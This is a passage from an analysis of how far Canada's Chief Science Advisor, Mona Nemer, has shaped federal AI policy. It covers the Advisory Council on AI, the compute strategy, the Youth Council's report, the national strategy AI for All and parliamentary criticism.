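The Italy-Canada working group first met online on 24 October 2024, according to the Embassy of Italy in Ottawa's *First meeting of the Italy-Canada Joint Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, and later met in person in Ottawa. In the embassy's *Statement on Canada-Italy Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence*, dated 9 December 2025, the two countries wrote that the group was preparing a project for 2026 to encourage the use of AI by connecting researchers with industry, especially small and medium-sized firms. The results would be presented at a workshop in Italy that year. Joint funding was still under discussion.

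The project is more about adoption than risk, although the statement mentions "secure and responsible AI". The Canadian Press (2025) reported that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, had that week announced an agreement with Germany on AI and other digital technology and two with the European Union, one of them on the adoption and responsible development of AI. Those agreements committed Canada to more than the project did. They came through the minister, who can make policy, while Nemer's group can only plan and recommend.

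As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the project or the workshop went ahead. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Italy Joint Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page mentions neither. In June, Nemer told MPs that her office had worked with the French and the Italians to develop joint work on AI in health, one of the group's original priorities, but she did not mention the project for small firms.

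## The office's part in federal AI strategy

If a minister with $100 million for research computers asks Nemer how to divide it, he has consulted her, whatever she answers. If she proposes giving a quarter to smaller universities, she has made a recommendation, which anyone who knows about it can compare with his decision. If he then gives them a quarter, she has influenced the decision only if he would have chosen differently without her. His officials might have put the same figure in a draft a month earlier.

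Most of the public evidence on the office's part in federal AI strategy concerns consultation. Much less of it covers what the office recommended, and very little covers what ministers would have done without the office's involvement.

### The Advisory Council on AI

Nemer joined the Advisory Council on AI when it was created. The government announced the council's 15 members on 14 May 2019, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio (Government of Canada, 2019). Bengio co-chaired the council, whose job was to advise on building up Canada's strengths in AI, spreading the economic benefits and keeping AI consistent with Canadian values.

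The council's first working group studied how to turn Canadian AI research into products and companies, and its proposals reached the minister in 2020, according to the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence's *Annual report 2019–20*. One proposal was to give entrepreneurs affordable access to AI computing, which became a federal priority about four years later. But the group's co-chairs came from a bank's AI lab and the National Research Council, and the annual report contains nothing about Nemer's own role.

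Nemer's views are also hard to find in ISED's *Meeting summaries*, which begin in November 2021. The summaries cover subjects such as the European Union's draft AI rules, a proposed Canadian AI law and a voluntary code for generative AI, but attribute opinions only to "members". In April 2023, for example, members suggested watermarking AI output and taxing systems that replace people. She may have proposed these ideas, opposed them or missed the meeting.

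Nemer's membership in the council ended in March 2025. On March 6, the government announced a "refreshed" council in *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025), without giving a reason for anyone's departure. Nemer does not appear in ISED's *Member biographies* for the new council. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that Ottawa had given the council a stronger industry focus, adding executives from companies such as Cohere, AltaML and Canadian Tire. That may be why the science advisor lost her seat, although the heads of Canada's three national AI institutes are on the new council.

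Term limits are another possible explanation. ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence* limits individual members to a two-year term, renewable once, but lets ex officio members stay for as long as they hold the jobs that qualify them. If the same limits applied from the start, Nemer was well past the maximum for an individual member but could have stayed as an ex officio member. Two other founding members, Bengio and Elissa Strome of the research organization CIFAR, are still on the council, so long service didn't automatically end a membership.

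### The compute strategy of December 2024

While Nemer was still a member, the government consulted her office on how to target the $2 billion that the 2024 federal budget had committed over five years to AI researchers and companies. (The government's figure of $2.4 billion also covers adoption programs and the Canadian AI Safety Institute.) The office wrote that this and other consultations resulted in the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy.

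The government had already committed the money, so the consultation could affect how it was spent but probably not whether or how much. The strategy aims to attract private investment, expand supercomputing and give researchers and companies access to it. Advice on how to balance these aims could have mattered a great deal, but the office's account doesn't include any.

It is also unclear how the consultation took place. The office mentioned Nemer's council seat in the same sentence, so she may have given her views at a council meeting. ISED posted no summary of any council meeting between 24 November 2023 and 25 June 2025, a gap that spans the period from the budget to the strategy. At the November 2023 meeting, the deputy minister thanked members for their work "throughout the term", which had begun two years earlier. The council may therefore have been largely inactive by the time of the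 consultation, in which case Nemer probably spoke to officials directly.

Members had also discussed the need for "sovereign compute power" at that November meeting, five months before the budget. Nemer may have supported the idea, but many others were also in a position to suggest it. The only evidence of the office's involvement is its own statement that it was consulted.

### The Youth Council's report

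The second cohort of the Chief Science Advisor's Youth Council wrote the office's *Shaping Artificial Intelligence for Tomorrow* (2025), which makes nine "calls to action". The council had 16 members at the time, half of whom worked in health.

The report is most detailed on health. The members cited figures from Ontario, where AI tools that write up medical visits cut paperwork by 70% to 90% and saved family doctors three to four hours a week. They also cited reports that transcription tools had invented sentences in more than half of the cases examined, and noted that reviewing every transcript could add to doctors' work.

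Some of the other evidence is weaker. The report puts the emissions from training a large AI model at more than 62,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, "nearly five times" those of an average car over its lifetime. That implies a car emits about 12,500 pounds in its lifetime, but a typical car emits nearly that much in a year. None of the nine calls depends on the figure.

The report came out late. Its cover is dated March 2025, and the office planned to publish it that fall, but the report lists 2026 as its year of publication (Office of the Chief Science Advisor, 2026). The reference list includes a web page dated August 2025, so someone probably revised at least the references after March.

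The delay mattered most for the eighth call, which asked Canada to make AI safety a focus of its G7 leadership. Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025, so the opportunity had passed by the time the public could read the report. At the Advisory Council's June 2025 meeting, an official described the G7's AI agenda as centred on adoption, energy and digital inclusion. Nemer has said that she forwarded the report to the minister, but she has not said when. If the call reached the government in time, it doesn't seem to have changed the agenda's main themes.

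Seven Youth Council members also submitted a brief on autonomous weapons to Think7, an official G7 engagement group. The brief proposed five levels, ranging from human oversight to decisions made by machines.

### Nemer's advice on AI for All

The government began work on a new national strategy in earnest in September 2025, when it announced the AI Strategy Task Force. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* page groups the members by subject, including adoption and commercialization. Both co-chairs of the refreshed Advisory Council were on the task force. The public sent in more than 11,000 submissions, according to VIATEC, a technology trade association. Cabinet ministers therefore had plenty of other advice on the subjects Nemer discussed with them.

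At the June 2026 hearing, she told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research that she had advised Solomon on "the missions" and on where to start with adoption and commercialization. A mission here is a program organized around a public goal, such as shorter waits for surgery. She did not say what she had proposed or whether Solomon had agreed.

According to VIATEC's summary, the strategy includes a $200 million AI Missions Program that starts with health. When Nemer described her talks with Solomon, she gave health as her example and spoke of "huge opportunities" there. Solomon may have chosen to start with health on her advice.

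Nemer may have been responsible for the choice of health, but it was also an obvious choice. Health takes up a large share of public spending, patients already wait too long, and AI has well-known uses in the field. Crediting her would require evidence that she proposed health before it appeared in a draft, and preferably that the draft had started with something else.

### The nine calls and the strategy

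At the same hearing, Nemer said that "a number of" the Youth Council's recommendations were in AI for All. The recommendations are public, so this claim is easier to check than her own influence.

The strategy has six pillars. Under the first, the government will modernize privacy and online safety laws and strengthen national AI safety capabilities, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) also promised entry-level AI training for all Canadians, AI literacy for a million post-secondary students, training for more than 3,000 educators, and access to "trusted AI agents" for every post-secondary student.

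The table compares the calls with these headline commitments. "Open" means that the commitments are too general to show whether they match a call. The full strategy is more detailed and may still address calls marked "open".

| Youth Council's call | Closest headline commitment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Close the digital divide and build equity, diversity and inclusion into AI policy | Free AI training for all Canadians | Partly matched: training helps, but people still need a good internet connection |
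| 2. Give youth a formal role in AI policy and teach AI literacy | AI literacy for a million students | Partly matched: it covers the teaching, not the role in policy |
| 3. Regulate the use of open-source and public data to train AI | None close enough to compare | Open |
| 4. Define privacy protections better in law | Modernized privacy laws | Matched in aim |
| 5. Create an ethical framework, including for AI that may exceed human abilities | Stronger AI safety capabilities | Open: safety work could inform a framework but is not one |
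| 6. Improve public education on AI | National AI Literacy Initiative | Matched |
| 7. Stop companies from collecting personal data without informed consent | Modernized privacy laws | Open: a new law could tighten or relax the rules on consent |
| 8. Make AI safety a focus of Canada's G7 leadership | Stronger AI safety capabilities | Partly matched: the commitment is national, the call international |
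| 9. Encourage universities to write guidelines on students' use of AI | AI agents for every post-secondary student | Open: access to a tool is not guidance on using it |

On this reading, two calls match, three match in part and four are open. Nemer's claim is fair if "recommendations" means broad aims. The government has begun to act on one of the two matching calls, since ISED lists the launch of the literacy initiative on 9 September 2026.

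But the two full matches, on AI training and new privacy laws, are poor evidence of influence because the government had heard both ideas long before the Youth Council's report. A working group of the Advisory Council had recommended public awareness and literacy campaigns by November 2021. The government was already trying to rewrite privacy law through Bill C-27, which the council discussed in 2023. AI for All would very probably have made both promises without the report.

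The Youth Council made a more unusual proposal, a "not for use in datasets" licence to protect software text from use in AI training. If the government adopted such a licence soon after receiving the report, that would be better evidence of the report's influence, because coincidence would be a less likely explanation. An official's memo citing the report, or drafts of the strategy from before and after it arrived, would be better still.

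Copyright lines do not show who contributed to a document. The copyright line in ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) names the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry. The Youth Council's report names the Chief Science Advisor in its copyright line, although the young scientists wrote the text.

### Criticism from MPs

Maxime Blanchette-Joncas, a Bloc Québécois MP, objected that nobody could tell who had shaped the strategy. He said the government had refused to give the committee documents from the consultation because translating them would cost too much. Nemer replied that she thought the participants' names were public. When he said information was missing, including the content of the consultations, she suggested that privacy might be a reason but said she didn't know the details.

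His complaint seems largely right. The names of the task force members are public, but they don't show what the members proposed. Nemer's advice to Solomon is also part of the input that the public can't see. She could reasonably want to keep a conversation with a minister private, but a short published note of her main recommendations would have let people compare them with the strategy.

The government set numerical targets for the strategy. Besides the target for AI adoption, it aims to create more than 250,000 jobs, White reported in *Canada launches AI strategy to advance digital sovereignty, adoption*, written for an association of privacy professionals. Kelly DeRidder, a Conservative MP, therefore went too far when she said she had seen no measurable indicator of whether the strategy was working.

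Nemer didn't mention these targets. She called herself "a big fan of indicators" and said each part of the strategy needed its own. For AI literacy, she would measure the starting point, the number of people reached and whether their views had changed. For health, she would look at faster access to care, regulatory reform and drug reviews.

Her answer suggests a better version of DeRidder's criticism. A million students could complete a course and learn little from it, and the government would still have met its target. Finding out whether the course worked would require testing the students before and after. Good measures are especially important because ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* commits the government to adapting how it carries out the plan as the world changes. Without them, it would be hard to tell whether the government was sensibly adjusting the plan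 or quietly abandoning its goals.

DeRidder also thought that the strategy neglected commercialization and that Nemer's advice on it had gone unused. She worried that another minister was now asking for "that same advice". Her claim about commercialization is overstated, since VIATEC's summary includes a $500 million fund to help Canadian technology companies grow and $700 million to give smaller firms more access to computing. Without knowing what Nemer's advice was, it is impossible to judge whether the government used it. DeRidder moved on to a question about her region, and Nemer did not address the point.

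### The commercialization request and the new council

Around the time of the launch, the other minister, Joly, had asked Nemer for advice on commercialization. Joly's request covers research in general, so it is broader than Solomon's, which was about AI. Nemer expected to have a better answer in a few months.

DeRidder still had reason to be frustrated, because the Advisory Council had sent the government recommendations on commercializing AI six years earlier. Nemer called commercialization "the million-dollar question" that successive governments had struggled with. In her view, Canada's research programs and innovation programs often don't connect. She also pointed out that Canadian businesses pay for less than half of the country's research, which is rare among wealthy countries.

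A university lab might use a research grant to develop an AI tool that finds promising drugs. An innovation program would help a company sell the result, but there may be no company yet and nobody whose job is to start one. More money for growing companies, such as the new fund provides, doesn't help much at that stage. Advice on this gap could therefore add to AI for All, especially if the office publishes it as a formal recommendation.

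In October, Carney launched the National Council on AI, which will advise the government on the goals of AI for All, including faster adoption, large Canadian AI companies, sovereign infrastructure and safer AI. According to ISED, it will build on the work of the Advisory Council and the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group without replacing them, while the task force has finished its work.

In its description of the new council, ISED promises members from the public and private sectors but names none and mentions no seat for the Chief Science Advisor, so it is unclear whether Nemer has a role. A seat would give her a regular way to comment on the strategy as it changes, which she has lacked since leaving the Advisory Council. But her influence would be no easier to trace if the new council, like the old one, publishes its members' views without their names.
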